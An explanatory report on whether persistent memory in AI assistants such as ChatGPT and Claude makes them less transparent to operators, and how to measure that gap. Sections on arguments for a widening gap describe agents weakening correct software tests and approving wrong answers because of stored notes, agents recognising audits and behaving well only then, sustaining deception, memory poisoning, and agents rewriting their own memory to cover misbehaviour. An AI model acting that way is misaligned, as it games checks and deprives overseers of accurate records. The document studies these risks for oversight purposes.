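# Whether persistent memory makes AI systems less transparent to their operators, and how to measure the gap

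## How AI systems keep memory and what transparency means here

Persistent memory is information that an AI system keeps after a session ends and can use in later sessions. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude have it, and so do many agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as file editors and web browsers to carry out tasks. The underlying large language model does not retain a conversation by itself. It continues the text in its context window, so if a new session starts with an empty window, earlier conversations have no effect. Developers build memory around the model to carry information from one session to the next.

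Developers build memory into AI systems because it helps. Du (2026), in the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes a debugging assistant that has no memory, so every Monday it relearns the layout of the same codebase and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Du also cites MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions. An agent with active memory completed over 80% of those tasks, while one that relied only on a long context window completed roughly 45%.

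Those figures measure usefulness, not transparency. Transparency concerns the operator, the person or organisation that runs an AI system and answers for what it does. The operator keeps this responsibility even as the material that shapes the system's behaviour grows and changes. The knowledge gap is the difference between what the system holds and uses and what its operator knows of it. There are arguments that memory widens this gap and arguments that it narrows it. Part of the disagreement arises because "transparency" covers several kinds of knowledge, and an operator can have one without another.

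### One fact, from mention to reuse

*Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of how ChatGPT's memory developed, uses the running example of a user who mentions a July work trip to Singapore in a chat. In the first version of the feature, launched in April 2024, ChatGPT saved information only during the conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember the trip. Each stored item, in this case a sentence about the user, is a memory entry. A system's memory store consists of all the entries it keeps at a given time, together with summaries and other derived copies.

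The stored sentence "You're going to Singapore in July" is out of date once July passes. The 2024 system left it unchanged until the user intervened. ChatGPT now runs a background process that changes it to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This is an example of consolidation, which means rewriting the store by merging, summarising, correcting or dropping entries. The model usually does the rewriting, and nobody has to ask for it.

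Weeks or months later the user, back home in California, asks for take-out that is still open. The system selects stored material and adds it to the model's input along with the question, a step called retrieval. OpenAI shows two possible responses to the same question. With the stale entry, ChatGPT lists places that serve food at 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore, while with the updated memory it lists restaurants around Portola Valley.

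Du writes this cycle as a pair of equations. Let Mₜ be the memory at step t and xₜ the input that arrives:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

Here π is the model, R is retrieval, gₜ is the agent's current goals and aₜ is the answer or action. U covers both writing and consolidation, and its inputs include the environment's response oₜ and any reward signal rₜ. Since R returns only a selection from the store, an entry can stay there for a year without affecting any answer. And since aₜ appears in the second equation, what the agent does affects what it stores, which in turn affects what it does next. Du points out that one bad entry can spoil the store for many steps afterwards.

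Consolidation also discards information. In another of Du's examples, the system replaces a record that the user corrected the date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1 with the statement that the user prefers DD/MM/YYYY. The new entry is shorter and easier to apply, but it omits the three dates, which were part of its provenance, the record of where an entry came from, when it was written and by whom. An operator who reads only the merged entry cannot tell whether the user stated this preference or the system inferred it.

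Repeated summarising makes the loss worse. Du imagines an agent with 50 interactions a day, whose 350-turn history has been summarised at least three times by the end of a week. An instruction given once, on the first day, never to call the production database directly may survive the first summary but be gone by the third. The example is hypothetical and not based on a measured rate of loss, although Du considers it close to problems people have reported with deployed chatbots and coding assistants.

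Retrieval also has a weakness, because it tends to favour resemblance over relevance. The question "Why did that crash?" may resemble many stored sentences more closely than it resembles the crash log that would answer it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 435 works, adds that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence simply because retrieval ranks it higher.

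### The forms that memory takes

A useful way to sort these mechanisms is by the place where the change happens. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, start from a "frozen" system, whose response depends on the current input and nothing else. They then distinguish three levels of continual learning, their term for adaptation that goes on after release:

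- In-context learning: information accumulates over the turns of one session and disappears when the session ends.
- Storage-based learning: the system writes to an external store and reads from it in later turns or sessions, while the model's parameters stay fixed.
- Parameter-based learning: experience after release changes the system's own parameters, such as the numerical weights of its neural network.

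A system can combine these. A stored entry can affect an answer only after the system retrieves it into the context window.

Persistent memory in the everyday sense begins with storage. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese report by 机器之心 on an Anthropic article about how Claude's agents remember, gives a similar definition from Anthropic, in which agent memory is knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps between sessions. This definition excludes changes to the weights, learning within one conversation, and compaction, in which Claude summarises old turns so that it can continue the same work in a new context window.

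The simplest store is a list of saved sentences, like ChatGPT's original memory. Past chats can also serve as memory without anyone writing an entry. On paid plans, Claude can search a user's earlier conversations, and according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, each search appears in the chat as a visible step. A summary condenses many conversations into a few paragraphs. Agents often keep text files that they open and edit. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, written for companies that build agents on its platform, describes a store as a directory of up to 2,000 such files, each holding at most about 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

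Other stores are easier for machines to use than for people to read. Some systems store vectors, which are long lists of numbers that represent passages of text. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a system can search millions of records quickly. People can't interpret the numbers, however, so they can read these records only if the system also keeps the original text. Other systems use databases or store working code. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves each routine it has verified as a small program that it can run again.

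Changed weights are the extreme case because they contain no entry that someone could open and read. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat this level mostly as a subject of active research. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed systems should keep learning, points to a product that already comes close. Cursor Tab, the code-completion feature of a programming tool, has cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours between use and an updated model. It learns quickly from production data, but that is different from an assistant storing one customer's travel plans in its weights.

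Consumer products still mainly use an external store, but the two best-known assistants have changed its form in opposite directions. ChatGPT first stored memories as a list of separate sentences. In April 2025 OpenAI added a process that draws on the whole chat history. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* dates the next update to June 4, 2026, when ChatGPT moved to a continuously rewritten memory that users see as a summary page. Some users can go back to the old list. Claude went from a summary to separate items. The older version of its memory, which some Enterprise customers still have, rewrites one synthesis of the chat history every 24 hours. The current version saves topics during the conversation and, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, shows them as a list of short files that the user can read, edit or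 delete.

From one session to the next, agents also carry permissions, credentials, lists of open commitments and the conditions that trigger an action, all of which Ding and colleagues count as persistent state. A cached credential, for instance, can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse, and an operator who reads every sentence in the memory store would not find the credential there.

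### Dreaming

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the word "dreaming" for memory consolidation between conversations. 机器之心 connects this with "sleep-time compute", a proposal by researchers at Letta and UC Berkeley to let a model use its idle time to reorganise the context it already has. In ChatGPT, the process runs in the background and the user sees a summary of the result. Anthropic offers dreaming to companies that run agents, as a job whose inputs and outputs they can inspect.

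Agents write to their memory store piecemeal as they work, and over many sessions it fills up with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. Anthropic's *Dreams*, part of the company's technical documentation, describes a process called a dream that cleans up the store. A Claude model that the operator chooses reads one existing store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, merges duplicates, replaces contradicted entries with the latest value and adds patterns it finds across the sessions. This typically takes between a few minutes and a few hours. The dream produces a new store and leaves the old one unchanged. The operator can review the new store, attach it to future sessions or delete it, and read a transcript of the dream.

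Review is optional, however. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), which announced the feature, describes dreaming as a scheduled process that can either update memory automatically or let operators check changes before they take effect. The feature is still a research preview.

An operator can steer a dream only in broad terms. Written instructions can tell the model to concentrate on coding style or to preserve certain content. An instruction to change one particular sentence generally has no effect, because the job writes a new store from its inputs instead of editing the old one line by line. The operator has to make that kind of change in the output by hand. Checking the result can also take a lot of work. A store with 2,000 files of maximum size would hold about 50 million tokens, though most stores are presumably far smaller and the dreaming job rejects those above a size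 limit. Even in a smaller store, a person verifying an entry may have to search dozens of transcripts to find what it is based on.

杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, lists five jobs that Anthropic gives dreaming: correcting errors in notes, linking notes into a kind of wiki, organising memory around a particular task, filling gaps left by earlier sessions, and promoting the most valuable memories so that they load at the start of each new session. Because a promoted memory loads whatever the user asks, its presence in the context window is poor evidence that it affected a given answer.

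### Operator, user and developer

The developer is the company that builds the model or product, and the user is whoever talks to it. With a personal assistant, the user is also the operator. When a firm gives Claude to its staff or provides an agent to its customers, the firm is the operator, and what it can see depends a good deal on which product it bought.

Personal accounts already differ in how much of an AI system's memory they show. Anthropic tells Claude's users that everything Claude remembers appears under Topics in the settings. But Claude can also search old chats, so information outside that list may influence an answer. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes its summary page as a high-level view that may omit some details, including details from sources the page does not show individually. Those sources can include past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

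At work, an employee may see more of the AI's memory than the operator does. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an organisation's owners can switch memory on or off for everyone. They cannot view or edit an individual member's memories, though they can obtain the entries through a data export. The audit log does not record members' edits, so an owner cannot tell from it whether an employee reworded an exported entry.

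A company that builds its own agent can list and open every file in the memory store, and the record of each session shows the agent's reads and writes. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* also mentions a log of which agent and session a memory came from. With a separate product, Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the company keeps the files on its own infrastructure. The agent's customers see none of this unless the company builds them a view.

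Developers can keep material that users can no longer see. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. Turning memory off also does not disable some limited uses of context in rare, high-risk situations.

### Three senses of transparency

An operator who calls a system with memory transparent may mean any of the following:

- Readable contents: the operator can see and understand what the store holds.
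- Traceable influence: the operator can tell which stored material changed a given answer or action.
- Predictable behaviour: the operator can forecast what the system will do.

The notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues shows how reading the store, tracing an influence and predicting behaviour differ. They describe everything a system carries with it, including memories and weights, as an internal state z, and treat its response to an input x as a draw from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). Reading the store means knowing part of z. Tracing an influence means knowing how the distribution would change if one item in z were missing. Predicting behaviour means knowing the distribution for inputs that nobody has sent yet. Someone who knew z could do the last two only if they could also work out p, which nobody can do by inspecting a large neural network.

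Pacchiardi and colleagues decline to evaluate systems by their internal state because most of its dimensions do not correspond to features of behaviour. They compare the problem to describing a person by genotype and past experience, whereas psychologists prefer traits. This is a good reason to doubt that reading a memory store amounts to understanding the system, but it applies less to plain factual items, such as a customer's billing record, which they treat separately and which matter in specific situations. An operator who finds an old delivery address in the store can predict quite well where the next parcel will go. People can also sometimes predict behaviour without reading the store. For example, a vegetarian who has never opened the memory settings can still expect recipes without meat.

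Suppose the Singapore traveller opens the settings in November and finds three accurate entries: the user went to Singapore in July 2026, wants hotels with strong air conditioning, and prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. The contents are entirely readable. The user then asks for a venue for the team's year-end party for twenty people, and the assistant suggests four restaurants with private rooms and no bars. The entry about quiet dinners may have caused this, or the assistant might have given anyone the same list. The user can't tell which from the entry and the answer, so the influence is not traceable. The behaviour was not predictable either, because the user had no way to know from a note about evenings on a work trip that it would affect suggestions for a team party.

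ChatGPT can show the sources it used beneath an answer, which would help here, although OpenAI cautions that they may not show every factor. The traveller could learn more by asking the same question in a temporary chat with personalisation switched off. Because a model's answers vary between runs, a single pair of answers would prove little, so the traveller would have to ask several times in each kind of chat.

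## Arguments that memory widens or narrows the gap

The Singapore traveller had three memory entries to read and still could not tell whether one of them had shaped an answer. An operator whose agent has worked every day for six months may have thousands. Researchers disagree about whether that operator understands the system better or worse than on the first day, partly because they compare different things, so both sides could be right. Those who expect memory to widen the knowledge gap mostly compare a system with memory to the same system without it. Those who expect memory to narrow the gap tend to compare text memory with learning that changes the model's weights, or with an agent that leaves no account of its work.

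### Entries accumulate faster than operators read them

The simplest argument for a widening gap is a matter of arithmetic. It has three premises:

1. The system keeps writing entries.
2. The operator has a fixed amount of time for review and learns what an entry contains only by reading it.
3. In an average week the system writes more entries than the operator can read in that time.

It follows that the number of entries the operator has never read grows every week.

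Suppose an operator needs 10 seconds to read an entry and sets aside 30 minutes a week, which is enough for 180 entries. An agent that writes 40 entries a day adds 280 a week, so 100 a week go unread. After 26 weeks there are 2,600 unread entries. These figures are assumptions, but the calculation works for any others. If the agent writes w entries a day and the operator spends m minutes a week at s seconds an entry, then after T weeks

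unread entries = T × (7w − 60m/s)

as long as the part in brackets is positive. With 30 minutes a week and 10 seconds an entry, the backlog starts at about 26 entries a day. A personal assistant that saves three sentences a day stays far below that, and its user could read everything new in under four minutes a week. A company with ten agents that each write 40 entries a day would be far above it, and one reviewer would see about 6% of what they wrote.

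Ten seconds is also optimistic, because it is enough time to read an entry but not to check it. If the reviewer needs a minute to find the conversation each entry came from, they can review only 30 entries in 30 minutes, and the backlog after 26 weeks is 6,500 entries.

However, this conclusion concerns the number of unread entries, which can grow while the share the operator has read stays the same. In the first example, the operator has read 4,680 of 7,280 entries after half a year, or 64%, the same share as after the first week. How much the other 2,600 matter depends on what they contain. Most may record where files are, while one could contain an instruction to skip a safety check.

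Consolidation can make the third premise false. The operator's workload depends on how many entries are new or changed since the last review. If a nightly job merges the week's 280 new entries into 120 and rewords 40 old ones, the operator has 160 to read and finishes early. If it rewords 100 old ones instead, the operator has 220 to read and a backlog forms again, now including entries the operator has read in an earlier version.

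The shorter store also has to be accurate. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), a study of how memory systems compress information, found that compression can remove both the source of a claim and the doubt attached to it. A remark such as "I think the supplier may have moved to Leeds" could become "The supplier is in Leeds". An operator would read the shorter sentence faster but be misled by it. In all five models tested, one wrong entry of this kind led to confident wrong answers at every later step in a chain, without any attacker.

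The result of consolidation also depends on when it runs. *Useful memories become faulty* covers five agent benchmarks and reports that the same experience produced different memories under different rewriting schedules. An agent that only kept or deleted raw records performed at least as well as every agent that summarised them. Those tests measured task success, not what an operator understood. *MemAudit* (2026) comes closer to that by measuring how much of a user's state can be recovered from a memory system after the interaction. It warns that a larger, more structured store can become harder to audit without clearly improving retrieval. So consolidation removes the backlog only if it leaves few changes to review and keeps the information an operator would need.

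Search tools weaken the second premise. An operator who asks which entries mention the production database gets an answer in seconds, whether the store holds 200 entries or 20,000. Similar tools already exist for records of agents' work. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that turns a long agent run into a labelled timeline, with each label linked to its source. The paper demonstrates the software on a run of almost 13 million tokens, far more than anyone would read. It also cautions that using language models for analysis leaves evaluators many choices, which makes results harder to reproduce and audit.

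However, a search finds only what the operator thinks to look for. Random sampling covers some of the rest. If 5% of entries are wrong, a random sample of 180 will contain about nine wrong ones, which gives a rough error rate but may well miss the single entry that causes harm. The review-rate argument is therefore strongest for a busy agent whose operator reads entries one at a time. It also concerns only the readable contents of entries, not their effect on the agent's behavior.

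### Readable entries do not show their effects

Even with unlimited time to read, an operator could not trace a memory entry's influence. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) builds a wider argument on this limit. It divides a persistent agent into five layers: pretraining, the later training that sets its values and refusals, the files that describe its character, its memory, and any changes it makes to its own weights. People can easily read and compare the character files. They can inspect memory but cannot fully see its influence, and they can hardly inspect weights at all. Tallam also assumes that the deeper layers matter more to behaviour. If so, the operator sees least where the most important changes happen, and a system can change considerably while everything visible stays the same.

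There is good evidence that memory influences agents' behaviour. *The Memory Trap* (2026) compared agents in fresh sessions with and without memory from earlier, harmless interactions. In one example, a user who had failed an exam asked for kindness. The agent saved a rule about empathy and later endorsed an incorrect solution. In another set of 50 cases, agents' own notes led them to weaken correct software tests, including tests that had caught a permission check giving administrator rights to an unknown role. The comparison does not measure whether an operator could foresee these changes. Still, an operator who read a note about empathy would have little reason to expect the agent to approve wrong answers.

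A memory entry is harder to link to its effect when a long time separates them. According to the survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), weeks or months can pass between when an attacker plants an entry and when it does harm, and a non-malicious entry can take just as long to have an effect.

The claim that the least visible layers matter most has weaker support. Tallam gives each layer numerical scores, but these are illustrations, not measurements. Two of the obscure layers, pretraining and post-training, also exist in systems without memory, so memory cannot be what makes them obscure. They also normally stay fixed between releases. Tallam accepts that post-training often outweighs shallow edits today, which is why a text instruction rarely overrides a model's safety habits. For current products with fixed weights, the argument therefore depends on the influence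 of one layer, the memory store. It would be much stronger for agents that retrain themselves.

Tallam also warns that if operators judge an agent by the parts they can read, those parts may come to look good while the cause of a behaviour moves elsewhere. This could happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone, because any process that improves an agent's results while penalising suspicious memory entries could favour harmless-looking entries that have the same effect.

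The argument applies more to general rules than to plain facts. The effect of a plain fact, such as the old delivery address, is often easy to guess. A general rule, such as one about being concise or encouraging, may affect thousands of answers on subjects that never came up when the agent wrote it, so operators learn least from reading entries of this kind.

### An agent that remembers its own past

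DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, gives a different argument that memory widens the gap. Episodic memory is memory of particular events that someone took part in, such as a trip to Paris, whereas semantic memory is knowledge of facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. DeChant argues that episodic memory would make an agent better at planning, solving problems and learning, and that these same abilities would make it harder to understand and control. DeChant names four risks: deception, improved situational awareness, unwanted retention of knowledge, and unpredictability.

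Memory could let an agent keep its operator misinformed for longer. An agent can deny everything without memory, but to maintain a false story over weeks, it has to keep track of what it did and what it told people about it. As evidence, DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to break the law in a simulation, deceived strategically about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. But a scratchpad is working space within one task, and the extra reasoning may explain the result better than memory does. The argument also assumes that the agent is inclined to deceive, and memory alone does not create that inclination. And if the agent keeps track of its false story in readable text, the operator may find it.

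Situational awareness is a model's ability to connect general knowledge with its own circumstances, for example by recognising that it is being tested. DeChant suggests that an agent could learn from memory when safety audits tend to happen and what they look like, and behave well only then. The operator would see good audit results and form wrong beliefs about how the agent behaves. Memory would add to an ability that models already have, since UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that leading models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. DeChant also points to a possible remedy, which is for the operator to leave earlier audits out of the agent's memory. Information about the agent's own past exists in few places, so it is easier to withhold than anything on the public internet.

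Retained knowledge is mainly a privacy risk. DeChant imagines a household robot whose memories let one resident spy on another, a company that gathers commercial information through the agents it rents out, and a government that searches agents' memories for signs of dissent. In these cases the operator or developer may know a great deal, while someone else is uninformed. The operator's knowledge gap widens only if the system still stores information the operator believes is gone.

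The argument from unpredictability bears most directly on the gap. Nobody can know before release which events an agent will remember, because those events depend on the people and other agents it meets. It is also hard to foresee how the agent will combine them. In DeChant's example, a household robot sees its owner go to the neighbour's apartment for sugar. Later the owner asks for cookies, and the robot walks into the neighbour's apartment because it never understood that the owner had asked permission. The robot's memory is accurate, and an operator could have read it without alarm.

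DeChant adds that a set of retrieved memories might together cause a language model's safeguards to fail, whether an attacker arranged the set or it came together by accident. Separate research has shown that safeguards can fail when a model's input contains many examples of unwanted behaviour, and that several hundred examples are more effective than a few. An operator would not discover such a set by reading entries one by one, because the effect depends on which entries are retrieved together. Even 180 entries form 16,110 pairs, and retrieval often combines more than two.

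The same difficulty affects developers who test a system before release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on agents that learn while in use, notes that automated tools can now put a model through thousands of test scenarios. Once agents carry months of memory, a fair test would need equally long histories. Testers could invent enough material to fill the memory, but they would struggle to reproduce chains of events in which each memory led to the next. The essay expresses cautious optimism that tests without such histories will still be good enough when memory is text and can change the agent only to a limited extent. On this view, DeChant's argument carries less weight for today's assistants than for agents whose learning has no limit.

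### Memory as a record

DeChant also gives reasons to expect memory to narrow the gap. As agents work for longer and with less supervision, nobody can watch everything they do, so operators need an account afterwards. An agent's memory could be easier to use than a plain log because people could ask it questions such as "what was different this time?" Explaining why an agent did something also requires an accurate history of what it did. A company or government could inspect an agent's memories to check that nobody had used it for a forbidden purpose, and if agents plan from past episodes, an operator could shape their plans by choosing which episodes they keep.

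*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives two more reasons why memory might narrow the gap. First, a monitor that reads an agent's text memories can see what the agent knows overall, as well as its current reasoning. Second, memory might make an agent's reports about itself more complete. Some developers remove a model's earlier reasoning from its context after each answer, so a model that has to explain an action may no longer have the relevant information. An agent with a detailed memory of the action would have it, though the explanation would help only if the agent was honest.

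At least one system offers this kind of record. *Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)* (2026) describes a design that lets a user or compliance officer see which stored material the system retrieved for any past response, which query found it, how the system weighted it and why. The system has been in use since May 2025, but the paper is an engineering case study, not a benchmark test. MOSS records only retrieval, which narrows the search for a cause but does not establish which of the retrieved items affected the response.

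Memory is useful as a record of an agent's conduct only if the record can be trusted. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, published by the nonprofit evaluator METR, reports that in recent incidents where agents pursued goals their supervisors would have rejected, the agents left a lot of evidence in their reasoning, logs and other recorded data, which made the misbehaviour much easier to notice. But Rein warns that such evidence is useful only while the agent cannot interfere with it. Most of the evidence came from records kept by the systems around the agent, whereas an agent usually writes its own memory store and can rewrite it. A memory store is therefore a weaker record of conduct than a log the agent cannot reach, and DeChant accordingly wants agents to be unable to edit their memories.

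Many stores also record their own history poorly. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of AI companions, observes that when users can see a store at all, they see only its contents at one moment, not what the system discarded or whether later events reinforced an entry. If someone opens the store in November to explain an answer from June, the entry behind that answer may have changed or disappeared.

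Text memory has a much clearer advantage over learning in the weights. The argument assumes that useful systems will adapt to their work in one way or another. If an agent writes down a lesson in English, someone can read and delete it. Nobody can read a lesson in the weights this way, and Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that there is no known way to reliably remove a harmful pattern from them. An operator who wants to understand the system should therefore prefer text.

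Even so, people may not be able to read memories stored as text. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a proposal for training models to write better memories, recommends penalizing length so that the memories continue to fit in the context window. It acknowledges that this could lead a model to write very dense notes that are hard to read. The notes might still be in English but contain abbreviations and references that only the model uses reliably. Text would then have less of an advantage over weights, although an operator could still see that a note existed and delete it.

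### Learning a system's habits

An operator who works with an agent every day may learn to predict what it does, even as it stores more that the operator hasn't read. Similarly, a manager learns which colleague will be late with a report without access to that colleague's memory. The argument assumes that the agent behaves in regular ways, that the operator sees enough of its behaviour, and that this behaviour changes more slowly than the operator learns.

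Memory can make an assistant's behavior more regular, and so easier for its user to predict. An assistant without memory may format a weekly report differently each time, and its user has to repeat the instructions. An assistant with memory can store the preferred format, so the report looks the same every week. DeChant makes the related point that an operator could make a group of agents more uniform by giving them all the same memories.

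Memory also makes it less safe to assume that behaviour changes slowly. Pacchiardi and colleagues object to judging a system once, at release, because its behaviour continues to change with experience. The same objection applies to an operator's impressions. A habit the operator observed in March may depend on a memory entry that the system rewrote in May, and the operator could not tell from experience until the behaviour changed.

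Operators also gain experience unevenly, because they see common requests many times and rare ones hardly ever. They may become very good at predicting the weekly report and no better at predicting what happens when an unknown role appears in a permission check, yet grow more confident about both. If so, using the system would narrow the gap for routine work while hiding it elsewhere. This is a reason to ask operators to forecast specific cases instead of asking whether they feel they understand the system.

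### The format of the memory

The UK AI Security Institute's view is that memory's effect on oversight depends on how a system stores what it has learned. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which the Institute published in May 2026, examines how people audit and monitor AI systems and investigate incidents. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-governmental organisations and universities, and treats memory architectures as one of five sources of information about a system. The summary that Taylor posted briefly states that current systems store memories in text, which supports oversight. It adds that future systems might use less interpretable formats such as vector memory, or continue to update their weights between sessions, and that either change could undermine oversight. The advice to developers is to preserve text-based memory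 where possible and to keep logs good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour.

This judgement is based on interviews, a literature review and the Institute's own analysis, not on a measurement of what operators know. It also concerns oversight in general, including work by developers and government testers. It implies that more memory need not mean less transparency as long as the memory is text, and that a change of format could suddenly widen the knowledge gap even if the amount of memory stayed the same.

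The Institute returned to the subject of oversight on 2 December 2026 with *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Its abstract reports that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the Institute expected. The abstract describes monitors that read agents' actions and written reasoning, but it does not mention stored memory. It therefore supports the general warning from May but adds no evidence for the claim about memory formats.

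Recent research suggests that text could lose its advantage over model weights as a way to store memory. *Route to Remember* (2026) compared memory extracted as text with memory trained into a model's weights. The two scored almost the same on questions about a single fact (69.3 for text and 70.2 for weights), on questions about time (61.7 and 61.3) and on questions that combined several facts (33.3 and 33.5). Recall from weights declined as memories aged, and after about twenty sessions retrieval from a store did better. The paper therefore suggests training recent sessions into the weights and leaving older material to retrieval. Nobody could read the newest memories in such a system, because they would be stored in the weights.

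Text memory did better than weight memory in one category, questions whose correct answer was that nothing had been recorded. This matters for transparency because an operator can search a text store to see whether it contains anything about a customer. With weight memory, the operator has to ask the model, which is more likely to answer incorrectly when nothing has been recorded than a model with text memory.

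Developers still have practical reasons to keep memory in text. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which tests an agent with fixed weights and an external memory, notes that every weight update requires a new round of evaluation and safety checks. It also found that accumulated memory transfers from one model to another, so a company can change models without losing what its agents have learned. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls it somewhat unlikely that AI companies will give the public access to agents with unlimited and unreadable updates. It calls internal use more plausible, especially for difficult research.

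The division between text and other forms of memory is not strict. That essay mentions methods that store a model's internal activity in a form that corresponds to an identifiable piece of text, so an operator might learn something from that text. There are also ways to control unreadable memory. Bennett, Zollo and Zemel (2026), in *Tell Me What To Learn*, object that existing neural memory, which stores information in a network's numbers, gives users no control over what it keeps. Their system accepts plain-language instructions about what to learn. A clinic could tell it to remember allergies and ignore small talk. The clinic would then have a better idea of what to expect in the memory, but it still could not read the memory to check whether the system had followed the instruction.

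### What each argument predicts

These arguments make different predictions about what should happen as memory builds up, and some of the predictions concern different senses of transparency.

| Argument | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Entries outrun review | Operators of busy agents have more unread entries each month and fail to recognise important ones | With search or consolidation, operators find important entries as reliably after six months as after one week |
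| Readable entries hide their effects | People who have read the whole store predict its effect on unrelated tasks hardly better than people who have not | Readers predict those effects clearly better |
| Past episodes make agents unpredictable (DeChant) | Copies of one agent with different histories behave differently in new situations, in ways their operators did not foresee | The copies behave alike, or operators foresee the differences |
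| Memory helps agents deceive and recognise audits (DeChant) | Agents that remember earlier reports and tests keep false accounts consistent for longer and behave better in tests than in use | Removing those memories makes no difference |
| Memory serves as a record | Investigators who have the store as well as the logs explain an agent's actions more accurately | The store adds nothing to the logs or misleads the investigators |
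| Operators learn habits through use | Forecasts improve over months, and by more than they would for a system without memory | Forecasts do not improve, or confidence rises while accuracy does not |
| The storage format decides (Taylor and colleagues) | Operators find and remove unwanted content more often in text than in vectors or weights | The format makes little difference, for example because the text has become too dense to read |

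The arguments from hidden effects and from habits conflict most directly, because both concern how well an operator can predict behaviour. If memory improved forecasts for everyday requests but worsened them for unusual ones, each argument would hold for some requests, and average forecast accuracy could hide the difference. The seriousness of the gap would then depend on how much harm an unusual request could do.

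## What records from deployed assistants show

Companies that run chat assistants rarely publish what those assistants store, but the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles users to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which they can pass on to researchers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed ChatGPT histories that 80 people had requested under this law and donated. Each donor was the operator of a personal assistant, so the histories show what a system held about its operator, but not how much of this the operator knew about.

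### How the study found the entries

The donors came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and at least 90 days of active use. About a third lived in the United States, and most of the others lived in Germany, Italy, France and Spain. Of the 80 donors, 58 were men. People who hand over private chats for research may worry less about privacy than most users, so their entries may not be typical.

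When ChatGPT saved a memory, it sent a short text to an internal tool called "bio", and the chat history kept a message confirming the update. Dash and colleagues searched for these confirmations and traced each one to the saved text and to the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 people. The entries came from 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 user messages, so about one user message in eleven produced a memory in these conversations.

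This method recovers what ChatGPT wrote over time, which can differ from what the store held on the day of the export. An entry that the user later deleted from the settings could still turn up in the old conversation, and the search would miss an entry that the user kept after deleting the conversation it came from.

The search also covers only the list of saved memories, which is the most readable part of ChatGPT's memory. It leaves out what ChatGPT draws from the wider chat history or from its newer summary-based memory, so the study describes an older version of the product.

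### Entries that nobody requested

To find out who had started each entry, the researchers searched the user's message for terms such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save", "add to memory" and "forget". Only 84 messages (4%), from 25 people, contained such a term. The researchers classified the other 96% as started by ChatGPT.

Keyword detection can wrongly count "Where can I store my bike?" as a request because it contains a keyword, and miss "From now on, call me Sam" because it doesn't. The keywords are also English, although 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. If English speakers produced half of the entries and all 84 detected requests, their rate would be about 8%, twice the overall rate but still small. Users could have requested half of all entries only if the search missed more than 900 requests.

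In a larger and less formal analysis, *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined 12,112 memory entries from 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan, and found signs that the user had asked ChatGPT to save the information in 0.6% of entries. GPT-5 assigned the labels. Garimella spot-checked some but reports no systematic comparison with human judgement, and calls the work a first pass. The method or the users may explain why this figure is lower than the 4% in the smaller sample, but in both samples ChatGPT saved nearly all entries without being asked.

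OpenAI's help pages differ on which details ChatGPT saves. *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details the user has "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember. The main memory page also includes details that ChatGPT saves because they seem useful. Someone who had read only the first page would expect a much shorter list of memories than most of the donors had.

Users may still know about entries they did not request. A user who writes "I'm allergic to peanuts, what can I cook tonight?" has not asked ChatGPT to save the allergy, but may well expect it to, and may have left memory on for that reason. The user may also have read the list of entries afterwards. But a person who asked ChatGPT to remember a project deadline in 2024 may have forgotten the request by 2026. The 96% figure measures who starts an entry, and it may be strongly or weakly related to the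 knowledge gap. The researchers analysed the donated files but did not test what the donors knew about them.

### What the entries contain

Dash and colleagues gave each entry to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, together with the GDPR's definitions of personal data. GPT-4o classified 28% of entries as containing personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, and 7% as containing data in the law's specially protected categories, such as health, religion and political opinions. By person rather than by entry, 91% had at least one entry with personal data, and 54% had at least one with data in a protected category.

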